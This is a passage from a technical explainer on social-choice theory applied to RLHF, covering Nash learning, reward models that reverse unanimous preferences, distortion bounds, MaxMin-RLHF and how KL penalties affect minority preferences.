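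In practice both policies also pay a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. The equilibrium is then unique, and it moves from the reference policy towards the lottery as the penalty weakens. If the reference policy gives A, B and C one third each, the equilibrium with $\beta=0.1$ is 51%, 24% and 25%, and with $\beta=0.01$ it is 52%, 11% and 37%. (These values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable with those in RLHF, because the game's payoffs are probabilities, not log-odds.)

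The method also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility, up to lower-order terms, when each rater contributes one anonymous comparison with Bradley–Terry noise.

### What Nash learning guarantees

Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives all the probability to a single response if and only if that response is a majority winner. In their model, a majority winner is unlikely when there are many responses, so the equilibrium usually spreads probability over several responses.

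But a response that beats each alternative by 51% to 49% is a majority winner, so it gets all the probability. If there are only two responses, one of them always wins. The benefit to minorities therefore depends on cycles among the leading responses, and the election data suggest that such cycles are often absent when there are few options.

When the equilibrium does spread probability over several responses, the probabilities needn't match how much support each response has among raters. B is the first choice of 30% of raters, but its equilibrium probability is 10%. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle, and one of them has zero probability in equilibrium even though two thirds of raters prefer it to a response with a probability of one third.

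Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which of the method's guarantees still hold if the payoff is a function $\Psi$ of the preference probability instead of the probability itself. This covers errors in the preference model, since one can treat its predictions as distortions of the true probabilities. They again assume no ties and no KL penalty.

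They prove that the game always selects a majority winner, when one exists, if and only if

$$\Psi(t)\ge\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{for } t\ge\tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{for } t<\tfrac12.$$

So a preference model can get the percentages badly wrong and still lead to the winner, as long as it predicts each majority correctly and gives each response a 50% chance against itself.

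If there is no winner, a natural requirement is Smith consistency. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it, and a Smith-consistent method gives no probability to any response outside that group. Shi and colleagues prove that, if $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, this holds exactly when $\Psi$ also satisfies

$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\,\Psi(\tfrac12).$$

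To guarantee a choice from the Smith set, a win must add as much to the payoff as the corresponding loss takes away. Suppose three responses form a cycle with large majorities, and a fourth loses narrowly to each of them. If large losses subtract more from the payoff than large wins add, the fourth response can be the safest choice, although it lies outside the Smith set.

For a preference model, the condition means that the predicted probabilities of preferring $y$ to $y'$ and $y'$ to $y$ must sum to one. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee this. A developer can enforce it by querying the model with the responses in both orders and averaging the results, but the model may still predict the wrong majorities.

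Many payoffs meet the condition, and they give different lotteries. With log-odds as the payoff, which Shi and colleagues describe as a natural generalisation of RLHF, the A/B/C lottery becomes 51%, 9% and 39%. With a payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers, each response gets one third. All of these are Smith consistent, so that requirement doesn't determine how often a model should give each response.

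Preference matching would settle the probabilities. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, it requires

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}},$$

so that if 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, the model gives that response 51% of the time. This plainly conflicts with always selecting a majority winner, which would mean giving it 100% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that abandoning the majority winner doesn't help either, because no smooth $\Psi$ makes the matching policy the unique equilibrium for every set of rewards.

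The proof covers any game in which a response's payoff against itself is a fixed constant and the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their probabilities under the target policy. Neither the constant nor the function may depend on the number of possible responses. To be the unique equilibrium, the target policy would have to earn the same average payoff against every response, and no such function achieves this for all targets.

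The theorem relies heavily on the requirement that payoffs not depend on the number of responses. Without that requirement, a game with the right equilibrium exists, but for a language model the number of responses is enormous and unknown. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods other than games, and a modified version of the RLHF objective does achieve preference matching when the Bradley–Terry model holds. But Shi and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to define preference matching outside that model, so a population such as A/B/C has no defined target.

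## Can a learned reward contradict a preference that every rater shares?

A fitted reward model can give response G a higher reward than response F even though every rater prefers F. This can happen because real reward models use the same parameters to score every response, so fitting one comparison also changes the rewards of other responses.

When all pairs are equally frequent, a learned reward can contradict a unanimous preference only if the rewards are restricted. If each reward can be set freely, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda score. Suppose every rater prefers F to G. Then any rater who prefers G to a third response also prefers F to it, so F wins at least as often as G against every other response. F also wins every comparison with G, so it has the higher score.

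### Rewards that are linear in fixed features

Halpern and colleagues describe one way to build a reward model. The developer removes the last layer of a pretrained language model and uses the numbers it then outputs for each response as features. Training fits only one weight per feature. If $\phi(y)$ is the list of features of response $y$ and $\theta$ the list of weights, the reward is

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle\theta, \phi(y)\rangle = \sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(y).$$

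Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call the study of such rewards linear social choice. They assume that each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, with personal weights. The reward model could therefore reproduce any single rater's ranking. The developer sees every rater's complete ranking and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} n(a,b)\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big),$$

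where $n(a,b)$ is the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. Setting $\ell(t) = \ln(1+e^t)$ gives the Bradley–Terry loss.

Their theorem covers every convex loss $\ell$ that takes a value below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either non-decreasing or strictly convex. For each such loss, the fitted reward reverses a preference that all the raters share for some list of responses with features and some population of raters. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) say in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the original proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that correcting it establishes the theorem.

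### A reversal with four responses

Ge and colleagues used six responses in their proof. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduced the number to four. This example adapts that version. Responses have two features, detail and caution. Two thirds of raters care only about detail, and one third care only about caution.

| Response | Detail | Caution | Fitted reward |
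|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | −3 | 0.88 |
| E | 1 | −2 | 0.51 |
| F | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the responses D, E, F, G from best to worst, and the minority ranks them F, G, E, D. The only preference they share is F over G. But when all pairs are equally frequent, the Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of 0.08 and caution −0.21, so F gets a lower reward than G.

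The difference is tiny because F and G are almost identical, but the same weights apply to new responses. A response with one more unit each of detail and caution than G would get a reward 0.14 below G's, although every rater would prefer it to G.

The disputed comparisons determine these weights. F and G are so similar that comparing E with each of them is almost the same as comparing E with G twice, and the same holds for D. If the rewards for D, E and G could be fitted freely, E would be 0.52 above G and D would be 0.36 above E. Moving from G to E adds one unit of detail and removes two of caution, while moving from E to D adds two units of detail and removes one of caution. The move from G to E should therefore raise the reward more than the move from E to D, although it adds less detail. Linear weights can do this only if they reward a loss of caution.

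The comparison between F and G pushes the weights in the opposite direction, but only slightly, because the features differ by 0.01. Ranking F and G wrongly adds less than 0.001 to the pair's log loss, compared with giving both responses the same reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure by the limit that disagreement places on the size of the weights. When raters disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction is penalized because it contradicts some of them. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different features, have the most influence on how the fit distributes the limited weight.

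An explicit limit on the weights can cause a reversal even with a single rater. Suppose the rater's own weights are 0.5 and 1, and the rater ranks three responses with features (1, 0), (−0.01, 0.01) and (0, 0) in that order. If the squares of the fitted weights must sum to one, the best weights are about 1 and 0.004, which put (−0.01, 0.01) last.

### A rule that respects unanimity

Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only the direction of each majority, and not its size, can always respect unanimous preferences if its output must be linear in the features. Their proof has nine responses, one of which beats each of the others by majority. Its features lie in the middle of the others' features, so no weights can rank it first. For each response that might rank above it, they construct five raters' rankings with the same majorities in which every rater prefers the middle response to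 that one. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same output in all these cases, so it contradicts a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

They propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which combines majorities with unanimous preferences. A response's Copeland score is the number of majority contests it wins. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each position to the highest-scoring response that some set of weights can place there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting all unanimous preferences.

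The rule guarantees the following:

- If every rater prefers one response to another, so does the result.
- If some linear reward agrees with every majority, the result is that reward's ranking.
- A response that more than half of raters rank first comes first.
- Moving the winning response up in a rater's ranking never makes it lose.

In the four-response example, the rule returns the majority's ranking, D, E, F, G. This corrects the order of F and G but follows the majority on every pair the raters disagree about.

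The rule requires data on which preferences are unanimous and which option the majority prefers in each pair, but real raters compare only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information by sampling. The guarantees also depend on raters' rankings being linear in the features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that otherwise there may be no weights consistent with all unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing.

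### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that reversals can still occur when the linear reward is replaced by a more flexible one, a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features. Their result covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss. A reversal can occur with only two features and three raters.

For degree $d$, the proof uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is four for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. It places them so that only one polynomial of degree $d$ or less gives the optimal rewards, and that polynomial falls as either feature rises. It then adds a response that has slightly more of both features than one of the existing responses. Every rater prefers the new response to the existing one, but the learned reward ranks it lower. The paper proves a similar result for neural networks with one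 hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the parameters stay within a suitable finite bound.

Any one of these counterexamples fails against a sufficiently flexible model, because the model can again set the reward of each listed response independently. But every fixed degree or width has its own counterexamples. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

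Hollender and Kraiczy also show that better data can help. Each comparison corresponds to a direction, the difference between the features of the two responses. In the four-response example, all the disputed comparisons trade detail against caution, and the only difference that increases both is very short. They prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about new responses, if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, all differences have the same length, and at least two raters have weights that point in different directions.

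The proof works because, with such data, each rater's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that rater's weights. If $\theta$ were wrong about a direction on which all raters agree, turning it towards that direction would reduce its angle to every rater's weights and lower the loss. So the original $\theta$ could not have been the best fit.

Reversals can still occur when the directions are uniform but the lengths differ. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences, but covering all directions evenly is hard with hundreds of features and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

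### Do richer features make the problem worse?

A reward model also gives two responses the same reward if their features are identical, even if every rater prefers one of them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features reduce this loss of information but expose more preference cycles, which no reward can fit.

Let $p(y,y')$ be the share of choices that favour $y$ over $y'$, and let $\tilde p(y,y')$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs whose features match those of $y$ and $y'$. If $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the log loss of the true probabilities, then any reward that depends only on the features satisfies

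$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\big].$$

The first term of the sum, the embedding loss, measures what the features leave out. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the reward fits the remaining probabilities.

In their example, preferences among three responses form a cycle. Two thirds of choices favour X over Y, two thirds favour Y over Z, and two thirds favour Z over X. The features are (1, 0) for X, (0, 1) for Y and (1, 1) for Z. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish X from Z. Y loses to X as often as it beats Z, so every $\tilde p$ is one half and the cycle disappears. If the developer draws both responses in each comparison uniformly at random, the excess loss is 0.038, all of it embedding loss. With both features, the best fit still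 gives all three responses the same reward, and the excess loss is again 0.038, but now it is all agreement cost.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound for any margin $\delta$ between 0 and ½:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; 2e + \tfrac12\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_\delta, \qquad \ell_\delta = \ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}.$$

The term $e$ is the average squared difference between $p$ and $\tilde p$, and $\bar P_\delta$ is the probability that three random responses form a cycle under $\tilde p$ in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided majority. In the example, with $\delta = 1/6$, the bound is 0.037 for one feature and 0.012 for both. If each richer set of features preserves every distinction in the previous set, $e$ can't increase and a lower bound on $\bar P_\delta$ can't decrease.

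The theorem covers only rewards whose predicted probability for each pair is no further from one half than the actual probability $\tilde p$. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the standard fit to the A/B/C population violates it for A against C, where the predicted probability is 61.6% and the actual one is 45%.

They measured both terms on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. They conclude that the richest features can be suboptimal. But if the richer features preserve every earlier distinction, their best possible fit can't be worse, because the richer model could assign the same rewards as the coarser one. An intermediate minimum must then have another cause, such as imperfect fitting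 or a limit on the allowed rewards.

Dong and colleagues also studied repeated training, in which each round shifts the responses towards those with high rewards and then refits the features and the reward. Neither term is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all remaining responses to a prompt have the same reward. This is partly because their update rule starts each round from the previous distribution and does not penalize departures from a fixed reference policy.

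### How often do reversals happen?

The theorems about unanimity prove only that a learned reward can reverse a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues looked for such reversals in data from an experiment where groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to 500 topics, with 2,000 statements and 768 features per statement. On average, the reward reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of other majority preferences.

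The paper also fitted a linear reward with its own method, which penalises reversals directly. Using the same features, this reward reversed only 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others. Most of the Bradley–Terry reversals therefore came from the fitting method, not from the limits of a linear reward. These figures measure agreement with the rankings used for fitting, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements.

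Many developers train the features along with the weights, and Halpern and colleagues treat the fixed-feature model as a convenient special case. Training the features makes the model more flexible, but the rewards for all responses still depend on the same network parameters. It is an open empirical question whether such models commonly reverse unanimous preferences.

Unanimity among many raters is also rare. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant when a few written principles replace the raters, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, few developers would want it to get a lower reward.

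A larger reward model can set the score of each training response more independently, which makes it easier to avoid reversing unanimous preferences among those responses. But independently set scores provide no information about new responses. The model can score new responses only because its parameters are shared across responses, so a model flexible enough to get the training comparisons right may still reverse unanimous preferences about new responses.

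## How much average utility is lost when raters report only which response they prefer?

The Pell Grant example, in which the reward model favoured the response with the lower average utility, assumed that raters always choose the response they value more. Real raters make errors, presumably more when they care less, so their errors carry some information about strength of preference. This information limits how much average utility a good method can lose, although it is not enough to identify average utility.

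### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose each rater compares X with Y once and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. In one population, everyone values Y 0.20 more than X, so each rater chooses Y with probability $\sigma(0.20) \approx 0.55$. In another, 75% of raters value Y 1 more than X, and 25% value it 5 less. The share who choose Y is

$$0.75\,\sigma(1) + 0.25\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.75 \times 0.731 + 0.25 \times 0.007 \approx 0.55.$$

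Both populations produce the same data, however many raters the developer hires. But Y is better by 0.20 on average in the first population and worse by 0.50 in the second.

This happens because $\sigma$ flattens as the utility difference grows, so a difference five times as large has only about twice the effect on the win rate. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist for every curve that is not a straight line. If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility, each vote would be an unbiased measurement and the average vote would give average utility.

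### Distortion and the parameter η

If no method can always find the best response, one can ask how much worse its choice may be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer this with a measure from voting theory. They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a rater with utilities $u$ chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big).$$

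The parameter $\eta$ (β in their paper) describes how strongly utility differences affect raters' choices. When $\eta$ is near zero, raters choose almost at random, and when it is very large, they almost always pick the response they value more. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of $\eta$ and the utility difference, so $\eta$ has a meaning only once the scale of utility is fixed. Dividing all the utilities in the previous example by 5 and setting $\eta = 5$ would leave every choice probability unchanged.

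Let $\bar u(\pi)$ be the average utility of a policy over all raters. The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of

$$\frac{\max_{\pi}\,\bar u(\pi)}{\bar u(\hat\pi)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy the method returns when it has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the best possible average.

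The limits on utility keep this ratio meaningful. If utilities had no upper limit, a tiny group could benefit enormously from one response while barely affecting the win rates, and every method would have infinite distortion. The lower limit of zero matters too, because a ratio depends on where zero is. With $\eta = 5$, suppose 75% of raters value Y at 0.2 and X at 0, while 25% value X at 1 and Y at 0. X then averages 0.25 and Y 0.15, so choosing Y loses a factor of 1.67. If the 75% instead value Y at 1 and X at 0.8, all choice probabilities stay the same, but the averages become 0.85 and 0.75, and the factor falls to 1.13 even though the absolute loss is still 0.10.

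### A limit for every rule, and a method that reaches it

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater contributes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12}.$$

The denominator is how much the choice probability rises when the utility difference goes from 0 to 1. The numerator is how much it would rise if $\sigma$ stayed as steep as it is at zero. The unavoidable loss grows as the curve bends more, and is about $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$.

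The proof uses a case where raters' choices can't distinguish one good response from many mediocre ones. Suppose $\eta = 4.6$, so that a rater picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Suppose also that 18.7% of raters value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses A over another response 99% of the time and the majority does so 39% of the time, which averages to 50%. Each rater values the other responses equally, so comparisons between them also split evenly. The data therefore give no information about which response is A, and with enough responses a guess will almost never find it. Yet A's average utility is 0.187, 2.3 times the others' 0.081.

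When each rater makes several comparisons, a complex rule might find A from patterns in individual raters' answers. The limit still applies to any rule under which a response that loses to every other by majority gets a probability of at most one divided by the number of responses. Nash learning and standard reward modelling without a KL penalty both meet this condition.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats by majority, achieves exactly $D(\eta)$. The proof needs one inequality. For any two responses,

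$$p(y,y') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar u(y) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y').$$

If a rater values $y$ more than $y'$ by $d$, they choose $y$ with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \eta d/4$, because $\sigma$ is steepest at zero. If they value $y$ less by $d$, the probability is at most $\tfrac12 - (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)\,d$. Because utilities are never negative, the inequality holds in both cases, and averaging over raters preserves it. When $y$ is drawn from the Nash policy and $y'$ from the policy with the highest average utility, raters choose $y$ at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. Rearranging the right side then shows that the best policy's average utility is at most $D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's.

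Reward models compare responses only through a shared pool of opponents, so the proof for them has to apply the inequality twice, which gives an upper limit of $D(\eta)^2$ when there is no KL penalty. Gölz and colleagues also show that reward modelling is strictly worse than Nash learning in the worst case. In their example, nearly all comparisons are against B. A ties with B and C narrowly beats B, so C gets the highest reward although A has a much higher average utility.

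The table gives the values calculated from these formulas. The first column is the probability that a rater picks a response worth 0 over a response worth 1.

| Error rate | η | Best guarantee of any rule, and of Nash learning | Worst case for reward models, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.4 | between 1.5 and 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | between 3.1 and 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | between 5.1 and 12.0 |

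Gölz and colleagues call the value of 2.3 quite reasonable for a worst case. The guarantees get weaker as raters become more reliable, because a rater who never errs gives the same answer whether the stakes are large or trivial. Errors show who is close to indifferent, provided that they follow the assumed curve. The older theory of distortion assumes error-free choices. Under that assumption, the loss can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even for rules that randomise, and the Borda count has infinite distortion.

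### When the policy must stay close to the reference

The worst case for reward models is much worse when training limits the KL divergence from the reference policy, because the limit may prevent the policy from choosing the response with the highest reward. The result then depends on how the reward model ranks the remaining responses, and it may rank them badly.

Again take $\eta = 4.6$. Suppose 98.5% of raters value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 1.5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The reference policy gives A and B almost half the probability each, and C so little that a limited departure from the reference can't raise it noticeably. Optimisation can therefore effectively only shift probability between A, with an average utility of 0.099, and B, with 0.015. About 60% of raters would choose A over B. But if C is more than about 125 times as common in the comparisons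 as A or B, the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B wins 2.5% of its comparisons with C, because the 1.5% of raters who value B nearly always choose it, and A wins 2.3%. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, and strong optimisation moves nearly all the probability to B, which gives raters less than a sixth of the average utility they would get from A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in examples of this kind the loss grows exponentially with $\eta$. If the developer also chooses which responses to pair, instead of drawing them independently, the loss has no upper bound that depends only on $\eta$. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in their model.

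These results require comparison data that look very different from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be exponential when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Kazusato Oko and colleagues, including Haghtalab, subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so the exponential result probably doesn't settle how much utility ordinary RLHF loses.

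Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $D(\eta)$ for every reference policy and every way of sampling pairs. Its opponent in the game is held to the same KL limit, so the policy performs well against any policy within that limit. In the example it would choose A. The guarantee also covers training with a KL penalty instead of a limit, because a policy trained with a penalty is also optimal for some limit. However, the guarantee only compares the policy with others that depart no further from the reference policy. A method that returned the reference policy unchanged would therefore meet it perfectly, because no other policy is as close to the reference.

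The bounds also apply to leaderboards such as Arena, which rank language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to people's votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could have much lower average utility than another model on the list. Arena also samples models unevenly, collecting extra votes on new and highly ranked ones, and under some patterns of uneven sampling the possible loss is unlimited.

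### Does MaxMin-RLHF prove that one reward model cannot serve diverse groups?

Average utility can be high while one group does badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) focus on such groups in *MaxMin-RLHF* and present what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their choice distributions. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the shares of each group that choose the first response, so if 80% of one group and 30% of the other choose it, the distance is 0.5.

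Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that RLHF would produce if it used only group $u$'s reward function. The alignment gap of group $u$ is how much higher $\pi_u$ scores than the shared policy on that group's own objective, its average reward minus the KL penalty. The theorem states that

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{c\,\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{\beta^2},$$

where $w_u$ is the group's share of the data and $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the features and the policy. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. With more, it is the amount by which group $u$'s distance from some other group exceeds everyone else's distance from that group, and the theorem requires it to be positive. The bound is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

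The gap is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_u)$, by the identity behind the formula for the optimal policy, so it is zero only if the shared policy is the one the group would have trained for itself. This suggests that the printed bound is too strong for groups that are nearly alike, because the bound is linear in $\epsilon$ while their gap shrinks with the square of the difference between them. The paper's proof sketch also squares the difference in rewards.

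The theorem therefore shows little more than that one policy cannot be ideal for two groups with different ideal policies. This is true however the developer trains the policy, including with the method Chakraborty and colleagues propose. Their method sorts raters into groups by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. It then trains one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off.

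Suppose there are two responses, and 80% of raters choose the first with probability 88%, while the other 20% choose the second with probability 88%. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response probability 50%, standard RLHF gives the first response probability 73%. The gap is 0.09 for the majority and 1.00 for the minority. If each group's two rewards sum to zero, the max-min policy gives each response probability 50%, and the gap is 0.43 for both groups. This policy lowers the minority's gap but raises the average gap across raters from 0.27 to 0.43.

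The method's result depends on the condition that each group's rewards sum to zero. Adding 10 to both of the minority's rewards would change none of its predicted choices, but the minority would then never count as worst off, and the method would train for the majority alone. The data can't determine how to compare reward levels between groups, so whoever uses the method must decide.

Unlike the theorem, the experiments show that RLHF with a single reward model can miss a policy that suits both the majority and the minority. In one experiment, the team trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and had little interest in length, while a minority of 20% preferred short ones. RLHF with a single reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short,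 which suited both groups because their preferences did not conflict.

A larger test used Tulu 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than chance on the minority. Policies trained on these rewards showed a similar pattern. In one dataset, the policy trained on rewards from the ten-to-one data beat the original Tulu 2 in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences, but only 45% judged by the minority's.

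The max-min policy scored 57.5% and 60% on the same dataset. But its reward models apparently came from evenly divided groups, so the fairer comparison is with the single-reward policy trained on even data, which scored 56% and 52%. The evaluation used 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both judged the responses and supplied the training preferences. The results support the claim that majority preferences can override minority preferences even when the two are compatible, but they are little evidence of how often that happens with human raters.

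### What richer questions recover

Asking each rater to compare X with Y twice would distinguish the two populations described at the start, provided each rater's errors are independent. In the population where everyone slightly prefers Y, 30% of raters would choose Y both times ($0.55^2$). In the divided population, 40% would, because most of the votes for Y come from the same people.

Asking raters the same question twice works poorly in practice, since people remember their answers. The results that Halpern and colleagues survey instead use different pairs, and connect them by assuming that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, as in linear social choice. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues studied this model with Bradley–Terry choices, and Luise Ge and colleagues with error-free ones. In both cases, one comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent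 population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types, and a developer could then optimise any measure of welfare. If choices are error-free, though, doubling all of a rater's utilities doesn't change their choices, so the scale of each type's utilities has to be set by convention.

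Some existing data contain this information. InstructGPT's raters gave complete rankings, so the developers knew which comparisons came from the same person. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use this link, because it treats every comparison as a separate observation of the same reward function.

Asking raters for the best of three responses can also help. Suppose half of raters give X, Y and Z utilities of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half give them −3, 0 and 3. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if each rater follows Luce's formula for choosing from a list, only 5% pick Y as the best of the three, compared with 33% of indifferent raters. Pairwise win rates can't reveal that Y is a compromise nobody strongly likes or dislikes. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that best-of-three choices identify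 essentially the whole model of raters' utilities, under suitable structural conditions. This inference assumes that each rater follows the formula. If near-copies or other effects make raters depart from it, the error can look like disagreement among raters.

Raters could also report how strongly they lean towards each response. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets each rater assign probabilities to the possible responses instead of choosing one. If these reports follow Luce's formula, the log-odds in each report equal that rater's utility difference, and averaging them across raters gives the average utility difference. In the two populations from the beginning, this would recover the average differences of +0.20 and −0.50.

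Small errors in extreme reports can change the result. The 25% who dislike Y by 5 should give it a probability of 0.7%. If they round this up to 5%, their estimated loss falls from 5 to 2.9 and the estimated average rises from −0.50 to slightly above zero, so the developer would choose the wrong response. Raters may also exaggerate on purpose. Park and colleagues address this with charges modelled on auctions, which make honest reporting each rater's best strategy. The proof assumes that raters care only about these charges and about how far the combined opinion is from their own. Ordinary numerical ratings have similar problems and also need a common scale.

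People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so decision times can show how strong a rater's preference is without an extra question. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Federico Echenique and colleagues that uses decision times this way. The method requires a model of how decision time depends on strength of preference. Raters also take longer when the responses are long or when they read slowly, and a developer who doesn't correct for this would mistake a slow reader for an indifferent one.

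### Is average utility the right target?

Even with perfect measurements of each person's utility, we would still have to choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of people 3 and the other half 1, so both average 2. The first response is better under Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, because $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$. It is also better under the max-min rule, which ranks responses by the lowest utility anyone receives. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average is not sufficient for alignment with a diverse population, and ask whether their framework could be extended to fairness.

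Adding up utilities also requires a common unit, which the Bradley–Terry model gets by assuming that $\eta$ is the same for every rater. Under this assumption, more consistent choices imply stronger preferences. But a careful rater with mild preferences can choose each response exactly as often as a careless rater with strong ones. If $\eta$ differs between raters, the model gives careful raters more weight in the average, although their preferences may be no stronger.

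Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 is also a moral choice, because it caps how much any one person's gain can count. Some older work on distortion goes further and rescales every person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. In the Pell Grant example, every user's gain would then count as 1, so the reward model would have lost no average utility by this measure.

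## Does training with a KL penalty erase minority preferences?

Even if a reward model correctly records that 30% of raters prefer a response, the trained policy may almost never give it. Maximising reward favours whatever the majority prefers, so the minority's response nearly disappears from the policy's output when the KL penalty is weak, and disappears completely without one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, blame the KL penalty because it ties the policy to a reference policy with biases of its own, but that is only part of the explanation.

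### Two departures from the raters' split

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the reward model fits this exactly. Dividing the optimal policy's probability for $y_1$ by its probability for $y_2$ cancels the constant $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With an even reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy reproduces the 70/30 split. The table shows how often it gives $y_1$ in other cases.

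| Reference policy's split | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 90.7% | 95.5% | 99.998% |
| 50/50 | 52.1% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 10/90 | 10.8% | 20.6% | 99.8% |

At $\beta = 1$, the policy's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference policy's odds. A 90/10 reference therefore turns a 70/30 preference into about 95/5. With a 10/90 reference, the majority's response appears only 21% of the time. Xiao and colleagues emphasise this bias and show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family doesn't remove it.

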